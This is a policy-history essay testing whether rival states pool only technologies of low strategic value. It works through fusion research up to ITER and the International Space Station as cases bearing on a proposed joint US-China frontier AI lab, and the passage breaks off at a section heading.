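# Rival States Pooling Only Technologies of Low Strategic Value

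## The claim and how to test it

Rival states pool a technology when their governments develop or produce it together while preparing for conflict, or for a long contest over primacy, with each other. The best-known examples are scientific. The United States and Russia run the International Space Station (ISS) with Europe, Japan and Canada. Both also belong, with China and others, to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, worked with Soviet institutes during the Cold War. Examples are much harder to find in nuclear weapons or in the industries that give a country its economic lead.

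The contrast suggests that rivals pool a technology only when neither expects it to shift the balance of power between them. The strong form of this claim is that rival states never pool technologies of high strategic value, and the weak form is that they do so rarely and only under special conditions, such as a danger both fear.

Which form is right matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposed that the United States and China merge two of their leading laboratories. In *From Russia With Love*, the economist Stephen Roach argued that if the United States and Russia could keep running a shared space station through the invasions of Crimea and Ukraine, the United States and China could work together on AI, quantum computing and fusion. One reader replied that the station was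 a bounded engineering project, whereas AI is also an industrial platform and a military capability.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2025) came close to stating the claim. He wrote that CERN, the ISS and ITER include adversaries, but are mainly scientific and have few dual-use (both civilian and military) implications. Frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset, and he judged a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". He looked instead to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who received technology and subcontracts according to their tier of membership. Britain's nuclear submarines also carry American missiles. Since governments do share strategic technology with allies, the claim is only about sharing it with a rival.

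If the strong form holds, a joint AI project between the United States and China (a single programme, sponsored and overseen by several governments, that develops frontier AI) would have no precedent, and the space station would be poor evidence of its chances. If only the weak form holds, the question becomes whether AI meets the special conditions. Neither form could show that such a project is impossible, because rivals have rarely had to decide whether to share a decisive technology, and a few refusals do not establish that they will always refuse.

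### Rivals, pooling and depth

Two states are rivals if, when they make an agreement, each is planning for a possible war or a lasting struggle for primacy with the other. The Soviet Union was plainly a rival of the United States in 1975, but it is harder to say whether Russia was one in 1993, when it joined the American space station programme. France and West Germany in 1951 were former enemies, and the United States and Japan in the 1980s were allies and commercial competitors. Agreements between such pairs can be instructive, but they do not directly test a claim about rivals. The United States and China are rivals today, even if their leaders are friendly in public. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported hand-holding and a brief hug at the November summit, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

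Pooling means developing or producing a technology together under an agreement between governments. It excludes selling a technology, stealing it and agreeing to limit it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and verify the cap by tracking chips. This would not be pooling, because the two countries would not build anything together. The AI safety channel that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) is not pooling either, because it is a means of communication.

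*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It uses "coordination" for parties that pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue it jointly. Pooling is a kind of collaboration.

The definition also leaves out private ties, because the claim concerns what governments do on purpose. These ties are much more extensive than official ones. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which the American company set up in 1998, introduced deep residual networks, a major advance in the design of AI models. Important knowledge passed between future rivals this way without either government deciding to share it. Official cooperation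 on AI is limited. According to Roach, the American and Chinese governments renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024 in a diluted form that leaves AI out.

Partners can pool technology at three levels. The first is exchanging results, such as measurements or designs that each has produced alone. The second is building separate parts that fit together. On the space station, for example, Russia supplies thrusters and the United States supplies solar panels. ITER's members also pay much of their share through in-kind contributions, which are parts built at home instead of money. The third is designing the technology jointly and sharing the know-how behind it. How much of this third level partners can avoid depends on the technology's separability, the extent to which they can work together on one part without revealing the sensitive parts.

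The argument from the space station to AI has a gap, because the station required much shallower pooling than the joint laboratory Goldstein and Salib propose. They want the laboratory to combine both sides' talent, knowledge and intellectual property, which is the deepest kind of pooling. A precedent for their proposal would have to match it in depth as well as in strategic value.

### What makes a technology strategic

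Belfield counts the ISS and ITER as projects without much strategic weight. Bucknall and colleagues cite the same two as examples of rivals cooperating on strategic technology to share costs and expertise. The two projects refute the strong form of the claim on their reading but not on his. They disagree about what "strategic" means, not about what happened in either project, so testing the claim requires a definition that someone could apply without knowing whether the rivals ended up sharing.

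The most careful attempt at a general definition comes from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. They asked which goods and technologies deserve attention at the highest levels of the state, and proposed that three factors multiply together:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Where externalities are large, firms or branches of the armed forces acting alone will not do what is best for the country. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality is rivalrous, so that one nation gains or loses by it relative to its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here. Because the formula multiplies these three factors, an asset that scores near zero on any one of them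 is not strategic, however high it scores on the others.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways an asset can score highly. Some technologies, such as aircraft engines, require so much accumulated investment and experience that latecomers struggle to catch up. Others serve as infrastructure and raise performance across a whole economy or military. The third way is through dependence on foreign supply, and one of their examples is nitrate.

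Chilean nitrate was important to Germany before the First World War because Germany relied on it for both fertiliser and explosives. It also involved an externality, since most of the damage from a naval blockade would fall on the rest of the country, and a private importer therefore had little reason to pay for a reserve. The damage was also rivalrous, because a German shortage of explosives would help Britain. Britain did impose a blockade, Germany expanded the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and Chilean nitrate never recovered its old position.

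Ding and Dafoe's formula needs an adjustment before it can be used to test the claim about pooling. They wanted to know where a government should step in because firms and armed services would otherwise get things wrong. They acknowledge that nuclear weapons may score low on externality, presumably because a military that wants the bomb needs no correcting. A definition that might exclude the atomic bomb is of little use for studying what rivals refuse to share, so the test keeps only importance and rivalry. Strategic value here means how much people expected a technology, when the partners made their agreement, to change the military or economic balance between them.

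The claim specifies strategic value at the time of the agreement to avoid hindsight, because that value can change, as nitrate shows. Ding and Dafoe observe that steel has also lost much of its former strategic value, so judging a 1951 steel agreement by today's steel industry would understate what the signatories put at stake. Fusion can be misjudged in the same way. It looks harmless to share because it has taken far longer than its pioneers hoped, but the officials who first opened their laboratories did not know how long it would take. Value can also rise after an agreement. Bucknall and colleagues mention AI in the early 2000s as a field that governments did not yet regard as sensitive, so cooperation from that period is weak evidence about cooperation now.

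A second trap is circular reasoning. If "strategic" means "whatever rivals refuse to share", the claim is true by definition and no historical case could contradict it. Ding and Dafoe rate ITER as important but not rivalrous, which may well be right. But if the reason for the rating is that rivals take part in ITER, the rating can't also explain why they take part. Secrecy rules and export controls raise the same problem as evidence of strategic value, since a rule against telling a rival something is itself a refusal to share it.

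Better evidence comes from what a government spent on the technology, whether generals or science ministries paid for it, what war planners and economic forecasters expected it to do, and what advisers told leaders in private before the decision. Such evidence is seldom complete, and officials in the same government sometimes disagreed.

### What would count against the claim

One clear case would refute the strong form of the claim. The partners would have to be rivals when they made the agreement and develop or produce something together under it, and at least one of them must have expected that thing to alter the balance between them. Joint design would count most against the claim. An exchange of results would count for less, because each side can choose what it hands over. A failed offer would not refute the claim, since the two sides pooled nothing, but it can show how far one government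 was willing to go and why the other held back.

The weak form is easier to protect, because a defender can call any awkward case special after the fact. The conditions therefore have to be on the table beforehand. Bucknall and colleagues list several reasons for rivals to cooperate:

- a risk that no single country can manage
- a technology that the leader benefits from giving away
- a wish to reduce uncertainty and unintended escalation
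- a cost beyond any one country's means

The first three motives depend on danger or on an unusual overlap of interests, and most deals between rivals involve neither. High cost is a motive for almost every large joint project, whether or not the partners are rivals. If rivals had jointly developed a decisive technology mainly to save money, that would be strong evidence against the weak form.

The weak form would also fail if strategic value made no difference. Rivals might refuse to share harmless technologies about as often as dangerous ones, out of general hostility or domestic politics. We could then infer nothing particular about weapons from the rarity of joint weapons projects. China's exclusion from the ISS is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since the ISS is supposed to show how readily rivals share low-value technology. Political scientists also explain such refusals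 with the theory of relative gains, in which a state may turn down a profitable deal because its rival would profit more.

### The eight cases

The first three cases originally suggested the pattern. In the next three, danger gave rivals a reason to share something strategic. The last two are groups of apparent counterexamples.

- Fusion research, from its declassification in 1958 to ITER, combines great economic promise with open exchange. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the international project while he led the Soviet Union, as Scientific American's *We Need Scientific Brainstorming about Shared Global Dangers* recounts, and Russia still makes components for it.
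- Space stations put rivals to work beside technology close to that of long-range missiles, so the partners had something to hide from each other.
- Particle physics at CERN and at the Soviet centres of Dubna and Serpukhov is the nearest thing to a baseline, a field with high prestige and little direct use.
- The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international ownership is the most direct attempt to have rivals hold a decisive technology in common.
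- Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defence with the Soviet Union shows a leader volunteering a major military programme to his main adversary, and how that adversary took it.
- Nuclear safety and verification brought rivals together very close to the weapons themselves. This case includes safety technology, which makes a dangerous system less likely to be misused, stolen or set off by accident, without making it more powerful.
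- Weapons developed with a rival or former enemy are the obvious place to look for a refutation of the strong form.
- Coal and steel, communications satellites and satellite navigation test the economic half of the claim. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) holds up one of them, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence.

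The nuclear safety case is the most likely to blur the line between the two forms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a treaty on underground nuclear tests while their governments kept competing in strategic technology. In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories taught their Chinese counterparts how to account for and control nuclear material, and in return visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, according to a history published by the American Foreign Service Association. The verdict on the strong form depends partly on whether such work counts as pooling strategic technology or only something closely related to it.

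These cases were chosen for what they can show rather than at random, which limits what anyone can infer from them. The claim came from fusion, the space station and particle physics, so those cases cannot also independently confirm it. The searches for counterexamples focused on areas where a refutation seemed most likely. Together, the cases can refute the strong form of the claim and show which conditions recur when rivals do share technology, but the proportion that fit the claim is not an estimate of how often rivals pool strategic technology in general. The record is also incomplete, because quiet refusals leave no treaty and a secret joint project might leave no public trace. The cases overlap too. Most involve Washington and Moscow, often with the same officials and scientists, so the eight cases provide fewer than eight independent tests.

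## Fusion research, from declassification in 1958 to ITER

Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei join to form heavier ones, as they do in the Sun. The leading machine for doing this steadily on Earth is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that Soviet physicists devised in the 1950s. Its fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that the electrons have separated from their nuclei. Coils around the chamber and a current through the plasma create a twisted magnetic field that holds the plasma away from the walls. Microwaves and particle beams heat the plasma past 100 million degrees. According to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026), 60 kilograms of fuel could in theory release as much energy as 250,000 tonnes of petrol.

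### Secrecy and the opening at Geneva

The American, British and Soviet governments began fusion research in the early 1950s alongside their work on hydrogen bombs, and kept both secret. Fusion produces neutrons, which can turn uranium into plutonium, so a working machine might have supplied material for bombs.

The Soviet Union was the first to disclose its fusion research. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet nuclear programme, accompanied Nikita Khrushchev to Harwell, the centre of British nuclear research. ITER's *60 years ago* describes the lecture he gave there, which revealed six years of Soviet work on controlled fusion. Britain and the United States were by then sharing their results only with each other. On 30 August 1958, just before a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, they announced that they had declassified their programmes, according to The Press'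 *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958).

Secrecy had protected very little. At Geneva, scientists from the three countries found that they had tried much the same devices and met the same obstacle, an unstable plasma that leaked out of its magnetic field. ITER's *Two weeks in September, 1958* recounts that the American physicist Edward Teller noted how closely the programmes had run in parallel, and that his Soviet counterpart Lev Artsimovich called for further cooperation. In their announcement, the British and Americans warned that useful power might take many more years of effort. The governments therefore opened their laboratories when they thought fusion was valuable but distant and none of them had a clear lead.

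Even among allies, the new openness about fusion results did not always lead to pooled research. In 1958 the directors of CERN proposed a fusion study with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, that might have led to a joint laboratory. British delegates resisted the plan, partly to protect their country's lead, and Britain built a national fusion laboratory at Culham instead.

The governments also opened only one branch of the field, magnetic fusion. Inertial fusion uses lasers or particle beams to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it flies apart. A hydrogen bomb compresses its fuel in a related way, so pellet experiments can help weapon designers. The United States kept important parts of this research secret until December 1993, when the Energy Department decided to release some of it. Physics Today's *Veil of secrecy is lifted from parts of Livermore's laser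 fusion program* (1994) reported that foreign scientists were already publishing similar work. By contrast, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information* instructs officials to presume that magnetic fusion technology is unclassified.

Magnetic and inertial fusion are useful to compare because both promise electricity. Rivals joined to build ITER, a magnetic machine, while the large inertial facilities remained national. This suggests that closeness to weapons kept rivals from working together, and that the prospect of large but distant economic gains did not.

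### The T-3 measurements

For a decade after Geneva, the two sides mostly exchanged papers and visits. In August 1968 Artsimovich told a conference in Novosibirsk that T-3, a tokamak at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, had heated its electrons to about 10 million degrees and confined the plasma far better than Western machines. Many Western physicists doubted him because the Soviet team had inferred the temperature indirectly, and a small number of very fast electrons could have distorted the readings.

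Artsimovich invited physicists from Culham to check the plasma's temperature. They specialised in Thomson scattering, a technique in which a laser shines through the plasma and the electrons scatter some of its light. Faster electrons shift the wavelength of that light more, so the spread of wavelengths gives the electrons' temperature.

The British team took about five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in 1969, within a year of the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia, and worked beside Soviet colleagues. They measured electron temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or roughly 1 million to 12 million degrees. The results, published in *Nature* that November, agreed with the Soviet ones wherever direct comparison was possible.

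Western laboratories quickly took up the tokamak. Princeton had built its programme around the stellarator, a competing design that relies on twisted coils, but by 1970 it had converted its main stellarator into a tokamak. Other laboratories built their own.

The Soviet Union had given its rivals proof that its design was the best available, and they copied it. A government that cared only about relative gains would have left its rivals in doubt. But Soviet physicists also gained, because the British measurements won them recognition abroad that they had not won with their own figures. The cooperation went slightly beyond exchanging results, since the two teams ran the measurements together, but they did not design anything jointly.

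### From the 1985 summit to the 2006 agreement

A shared machine became practical once every major laboratory was working on tokamaks. From 1979, American, Soviet, European and Japanese physicists met in Vienna under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to sketch a design for one, called INTOR, but no government had promised to build it.

Mikhail Gorbachev, whose adviser Evgeny Velikhov was a fusion physicist, raised the idea of cooperating on fusion at his first summit with Ronald Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985. The two leaders argued over Reagan's missile defence programme, but both wanted something to show for the meeting, and they agreed on a statement calling for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion. Some Pentagon officials were less keen because they feared that Soviet engineers would pick up technology with military uses.

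According to Asia Times, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Euratom agreed in 1986 to design a large reactor together and began work on the concept in 1988. A joint team based in Garching, West Germany, finished the concept in 1990. This is the strongest evidence from fusion research against the claim that rival states pool only technologies of low strategic value. The two superpowers were still rivals, and their engineers designed a machine together instead of dividing it into parts. However, they produced only a design, and none of the four parties had committed to building the reactor.

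Detailed engineering began in 1992, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union. The United States then nearly ended the project, for reasons that had little to do with Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* recounts that Congress provided 40% less for fusion in the 1996 fiscal year than the Energy Department had requested, and told the department to emphasise science. Congress later refused to support a reactor expected to cost around $10 billion, and the United States left in 1999. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and in 2001 approved a smaller design at about half the price.

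President George W. Bush announced the American return to ITER in January 2003. China entered the negotiations at almost the same time, South Korea later that year, and India in 2005. The United States had left when Russia was weak and friendly, and it came back as China, a rising competitor, was joining. Price seems to have mattered more to Washington than who the other partners were. It accepted China as a partner in ITER but kept it out of the International Space Station.

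The hardest dispute was between allies, Japan and Europe, which each wanted to host the reactor. The parties did not settle on Cadarache, in southern France, until June 2005. According to the European Commission, Japan received in return European support for a Japanese director general, extra staff posts, and manufacturing work, worth about 10% of construction costs, that Europe would otherwise have kept. The seven parties signed the ITER agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006.

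### How ITER shares technology

Europe pays about 45.6% of ITER's cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9.1% each. Members make nine-tenths of these contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each member has a domestic agency that places contracts with its own industry, and the ITER Organization assembles the parts in France.

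ITER's members duplicated much of the difficult work instead of assigning each type of part to the cheapest competent supplier, because each wanted its own companies to learn it. For example, Europe, India, Japan and Russia all make gyrotrons, the powerful microwave tubes that heat the plasma. According to ITER's *First Russian gyrotrons installed*, the Russian and Japanese tubes meet the same requirements with different designs. Gyrotrons also have military uses, including an American weapon that repels people by heating their skin. Separability is high because a supplier can deliver a tube that fits without teaching anyone else how to make it.

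The seven parties agreed to share some know-how. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) includes the full text of their agreement, which distinguishes knowledge by who created it, whether it is secret, and what a partner wants it for.

| Knowledge | Use in publicly funded fusion research | Use in commercial fusion power |
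|---|---|---|
| Created by a member in its work for ITER | Free licence for all members | Licence on terms no worse than outsiders get |
| Created by the ITER Organization | Free licence for all members | Licence on terms no worse than outsiders get |
| Owned beforehand, not secret, and needed for ITER | Free licence for all members | Owner must try to offer a licence or the part |
| Trade secrets inside a part and needed for ITER | Free for the ITER Organization, in confidence; owner must try to sell members a licence or the part | Owner must try to offer a licence or the part |

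Members therefore share new research results most freely, and the manufacturing secrets that companies brought with them least freely. The agreement encourages, but does not require, members to license technology for uses outside fusion. A member that leaves keeps its existing licences and remains bound by those it has granted.

Members also promise to use whatever they gain through ITER only for peaceful purposes, and not to pass it to anyone who would use it for nuclear weapons. The promise does not cover technology they develop independently, and the agreement creates no inspectorate to check compliance. The agreement also does not require members to transfer technology against their own export controls, so each government keeps a veto over its most sensitive exports.

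ITER's members share the reactor's technology only in part. They designed the reactor as a whole together and all received the plans, but they build its parts separately and can keep much of the manufacturing know-how to themselves.

### Cost, schedule and Russian deliveries

ITER is late and far over budget. Its construction budget began at €6 billion, and the ITER Organization put the total at about €22 billion in 2021, according to Asia Times. The US Energy Department has estimated $65 billion. The estimates differ widely partly because members contribute components, which each country prices in its own way. Feore reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. If the other members' costs rose in proportion, the total would be about €57 billion, though this is a rough estimate because Europe has extra duties as host.

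ITER's current plan dates from 2024. The Fusion Report's *Is ITER Even Relevant Anymore?* (2026) gives 2034 for the first plasma, nine years later than the previous target, and 2039 for operation with deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that would fuel a power station. Fusion with deuterium alone should begin in 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. Some of the delay comes from repairs to faulty joints in the vacuum vessel and to cooling pipes. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director general, says these repairs have gone to plan.

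Assembly has recently gone better. Engineers installed the seventh of the reactor core's nine sections on 25 and 26 November 2026 and expect to fit the last two by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). They had installed the sixth almost six months early.

Russia has kept delivering equipment for ITER since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That June the White House said it would wind down research ties with Russian government institutions, but it had no authority to end Russia's ITER membership (Ambrose, 2022). In November Russia shipped a ring-shaped magnet nine metres wide (Euronews, *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France*, 2022). A large test facility followed in 2025, and the first three Russian gyrotrons were in place by mid-2026.

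The agreement helps to explain why the partnership survived, since it contains no procedure for expelling a member. Any party except Europe, the host, may withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of construction costs. According to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, when members of the European Parliament asked how to end ITER's dependence on Russia, the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a state could leave only by its own choice. Ukrainian critics want at least an open debate about Russia's place in ITER. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) argues that a state that systematically violates international law should not keep its place without question.

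Legal obligation can't explain all of the cooperation with Russia, because the partners have also chosen new joint work that they weren't committed to in 2006. ITER now needs 72 gyrotrons instead of 24, and Russia may supply 24 of the extra 48, which would bring its total to 32. In June 2026 the ITER Organization signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, where the British team had measured T-3. ITER (2026) lists possible joint studies of sudden losses of plasma control and joint training for tokamak operators.

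### Whether pooling shrank as commercial fusion came nearer

If rivals share only what has little strategic value, they should share less as that value rises. Fusion can test this prediction because governments and investors now treat it as a future industry. Investors put a record $4.48 billion into fusion companies worldwide in the year to July 2026 (Tracey, 2026, *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn*).

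China has spent heavily on its own fusion facilities. Ylli Bajraktari, head of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told a London conference in April 2026 that China had put $6.5 billion into fusion infrastructure in about three years, and that some estimates were as high as $13 billion. In 2025 the government also created a state company, China Fusion Energy Co, with registered capital of 15 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion). China's new five-year plan names fusion as one of eight frontier technologies, according to *China's Fusion Reactor on Track for Ignition by 2027, Threatening U.S. Lead* (Zaremba, 2026).

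The United States relies more on private firms. Congress gave the Energy Department's fusion science programme about $790 million for the 2025 fiscal year, which also covers the American contribution to ITER. China spends well over twice as much a year by Bajraktari's lower figure. But he was arguing for more Western spending, and the American figure leaves out private investment and the giant laser at the Livermore weapons laboratory. In June 2026 the department published a final roadmap that aims for commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s and for American leadership in what it treats as a global race (Xinhua, *U.S. releases roadmap for fusion science, technology*, 2026).

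Most of the restrictions that affect fusion come from broader rules. Since April 2025 an American law has generally barred Chinese and Russian citizens from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, including Livermore. That month China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals. One of them, yttrium, goes into the superconducting tape that some companies use for compact fusion magnets. The Energy Department's fusion adviser, Jennifer Arrigo, told Asia Times that the department also wants to rely less on Chinese parts and to build a supply chain at home and among allies. Bajraktari called for cooperation too, but among Western countries and Japan, so that they could beat China.

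None of this has yet shrunk ITER. All seven members remain, and the United States has delivered every part of the reactor's central magnet, according to US ITER (2026). China has moved closer to the project. In September 2026 ITER signed a cooperation agreement at an event hosted by China Fusion Energy Co in Vienna, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). But the balance has changed, with most of the new money going to machines that one country or company controls. Bucknall and colleagues note that private start-ups are on track to overtake ITER.

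Laban Coblentz, ITER's chief strategic adviser, sees less conflict between the two kinds of effort. He argues that national programmes could complement one another, and hopes that barriers between the United States and China will fall. There is good evidence for his view. China's EAST tokamak and France's WEST both run experiments that help ITER prepare, and Chinese companies have gained experience by making ITER's parts. Becoulet says that ITER's staff, at the request of its governing council, have also opened design documents to private companies and begun to publish some of their software. National programmes that learn from ITER have a reason to keep supporting it.

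This optimistic reading fits plans for the next generation of machines less well, because the rivals are pursuing separate programmes and the United States and China have no plan to build a power station together. China aims to finish an engineering test reactor around 2035 and a commercial demonstration plant about ten years later. The United States backs pilot plants that its own companies would build. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy to prepare for Europe's first commercial plants.

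The 2006 ITER agreement already treated research and commercial use differently, with free licences for public research and negotiated terms for commercial power. The governments had agreed to run the experiment together and compete to commercialise the results, so they did not abandon a plan for joint commercial development because fusion became more valuable. As fusion approaches the market, more of the work becomes competitive, without any member having to leave ITER.

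## Space stations, from Apollo-Soyuz to the exclusion of China

Crewed spaceflight, unlike fusion power, was already practical when rivals began to cooperate on it. It also depended on rockets adapted from long-range missiles. A modified Soviet missile put the first human into orbit in 1961, and a modified American one carried John Glenn there a year later. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless docked two spacecraft in 1975, and the United States and Russia have run the ISS together since 1998, though China has never been a partner in it.

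### The docking of 1975

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to link an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. Before engineers from NASA, the American space agency, flew to Moscow for talks in October 1970, American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had warned them not to hope for an early agreement, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project. They predicted that the Soviets would talk at length and then refuse to cooperate.

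Existing spacecraft docked by pushing a probe on one into a socket on the other, and the American and Soviet versions did not match. The two teams therefore designed an "androgynous" mechanism with similar halves, either of which could catch the other, so neither superpower had to accept a permanently passive role. In November 1971, according to Apollo Explorer, the Americans proposed a version with four guides to steer the halves together, and the Soviets made a counterproposal. The mechanism that flew had three guides. Each country built its own half to common dimensions, with hydraulic shock absorbers on the American side and electromechanical ones on the Soviet side. Jenks writes in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* that the engineers knew they were designing political goals into the hardware.

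The United States and the Soviet Union were undoubted rivals, and they jointly designed only the connector between their craft. Much of the other work was exchanging information so that the two craft could meet safely. In 1973, for example, joint working groups agreed on a common model for calculating trajectories and discussed surface materials, external lights and control systems, according to Apollo Explorer. The Soviets also explained the 1971 accident in which a returning Soyuz leaked air, killing its three cosmonauts, and in 1975 they showed the American crew their launch site at Baikonur. Neither side gave the other the designs of its rockets.

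The spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for nearly two days, and the crews carried out five joint experiments. They moved between the ships through an airlock that NASA had designed and built. They needed it because Apollo's crew breathed almost pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure, whereas Soyuz carried ordinary air.

American critics of Apollo-Soyuz complained that the Soviet Union was getting a close look at superior American engineering and project management and giving little back. NASA replied that the two sides exchanged only what they needed to fly together. The design of the docking mechanism supports NASA's claim about hardware, since each side could build its half without learning how the other side built its own. The claim is harder to judge for management know-how, because nobody can easily measure what engineers learn from watching a rival run a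 project.

NASA had meant Apollo-Soyuz as a first step towards common hardware for routine missions and rescues. In 1977 the two governments agreed to study docking the American Space Shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station, but the talks stalled the next year as relations worsened and American officials worried about technology transfer. In 1982 Ronald Reagan let the wider space agreement lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. General hostility was enough to end the cooperation, even though docking had become no more useful in war. This is evidence against explaining every refusal by strategic value.

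### Why the United States brought Russia into the station

Reagan had ordered a permanent American station in 1984 and invited friends and allies to join. By 1993 the project was badly over budget, and that June it survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. Russia had long experience of running stations and a working one, Mir, but little money for a successor. In September the two governments agreed in outline to combine their plans, and in December Russia accepted a formal invitation from the existing partners.

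Russian experience was valuable to NASA, whose longest crewed flight had lasted 84 days. During the preparatory Shuttle-Mir programme, seven American astronauts each spent 115 to 188 days on Mir. NASA and its Russian counterpart said the programme was meant to lay a foundation for later cooperation and reduce the risks of building the ISS. They signed a $400 million contract for supplies and services on 23 June 1994. In *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put NASA's purchases from Russia at nearly $650 million for the 1994 to 1997 fiscal years. It judged the foreign policy gains as important to the United States as the technical ones, and noted that officials hoped the work would help stabilise Russia.

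They also hoped to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for other buyers. In 1991 a Russian agency had agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, along with the technology to make them. The United States said the deal broke international controls on missile technology, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian agencies. Russia backed down in July 1993. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), the head of Russia's space agency, Yuri Koptev, explained to parliament that the Indian contract was worth $350 million, whereas staying on good terms with Washington would bring in about $600 million and remove a possible competitor from the launch market.

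Russia then sold India finished engines without the know-how to build them. The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reported a deal for four engines, with provision for three more, and an Indian plan to develop its own by the end of 1998. India did not successfully fly an engine of its own until 2014, so the American pressure probably delayed India by years.

Zaborsky (2000) describes a similar policy towards commercial launches, in which the State and Defense Departments used access to the American market to encourage Russia, Ukraine and China to restrain their missile exports. Congress made the link between space cooperation and nonproliferation explicit in 2000, when it barred most new payments to Russia for the station unless the president certified that Russia was not helping Iran with missiles or weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 it made an exception because NASA needed seats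 on Soyuz.

It is doubtful that Russia was still a rival of the United States in 1993. Both countries still had nuclear forces built to fight each other, but Washington was trying to keep the Russian government from collapsing. Some Russians thought the terms of cooperation in space were those of a defeated country. Down To Earth's *Russia's role raises hopes and fears* quotes a report by the cosmonaut training centre near Moscow. The report warned that Russia would become a "minor player" and said it was selling know-how to the United States for $800 million after spending far more to develop it.

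Russia had more bargaining power than Germany did in 1945, when the Allies simply took German rockets and engineers. Russia kept its industry, received payment and supplied modules that the station could not do without. The deal was more like a rich company buying into a poorer competitor's business, so it is weak evidence that rivals will start a joint project. The decisions to continue the station after 2014 are better evidence about rivals, though most of it was already in orbit by then.

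### The 1998 agreement

In Washington on 29 January 1998, the partners signed the agreement that governs the station. Its English text appears in the Dutch government's *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). The agreement gives the United States the lead in overall management, integration and safety requirements, although the partners aim to make joint decisions by consensus.

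Below that level, the station is a collection of national modules. Each partner owns the modules it provides, registers them as its own space objects, and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its citizens on board. It also designs them and may decide alone on design questions that affect no other partner. For patent purposes, an invention made inside a module counts as made in the country that registered the module. The partner that provides a module is not always the country that built it. A Russian company built Zarya, the first module in orbit, but the United States paid for it and owns it.

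The agreement limits the data that partners must share, although its first article describes a "genuine partnership". Partners must transfer the technical data and goods that both the giver and the receiver consider necessary for the work, but not in breach of their own laws. They normally share without restriction what others need to connect modules and operate them safely. But they may restrict detailed design, manufacturing and processing data, even when safety requires its transfer. A partner can mark such data as subject to export control, and the receiver may then use it only for the station. Partners transfer classified material only if both sides agree.

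The station's partners designed separate modules and agreed on how to join them. This is the middle level of pooling, and it requires less sharing of know-how than ITER does.

The partners also tried to avoid paying one another. Each bears the cost of its own modules and a fair share of common operating costs, which it can pay through work or barter. But NASA had to buy seats on Russia's Soyuz from 2011, when it retired the Shuttle, until 2020, when SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying crews. NASA's inspector general put the cost of 70 seats between 2006 and 2020 at about $3.9 billion, far more than the payments of the 1990s.

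Any country may leave on a year's notice, and the agreement has no procedure for expelling one. If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian robotic equipment, in return for compensation. Russia has no such duty, so it could threaten to take its contribution with it, although the partners must try to negotiate terms for any departure.

### How the two halves depend on each other

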